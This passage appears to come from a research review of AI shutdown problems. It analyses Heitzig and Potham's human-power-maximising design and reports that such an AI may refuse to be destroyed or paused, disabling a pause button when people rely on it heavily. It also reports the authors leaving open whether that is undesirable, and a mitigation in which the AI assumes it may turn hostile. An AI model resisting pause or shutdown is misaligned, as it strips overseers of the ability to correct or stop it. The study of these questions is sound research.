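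The conditions resemble the bound λ·r for the priced agent. The AI's reason to resist grows with the chance of being stopped and with how much would be lost, but the loss now falls on the human rather than the task. An AI that people rely on heavily therefore has more reason to keep them from pausing it, and destroying it would make the loss permanent. Heitzig and Potham say the design might lead the AI to refuse to be destroyed, and sometimes even to be paused. They leave open whether this is undesirable, since by their measure it happens only when it increases human power. That reasoning depends on how well the measure captures human power. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach and have not yet tested it with real people.

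One proposal is to make the AI assume that, at any time, it may turn into a random or hostile agent with some small probability. It then has a reason to keep people from depending on it. The less people depend on it, the smaller the gap y − x, and the less it gains by disabling the pause button.
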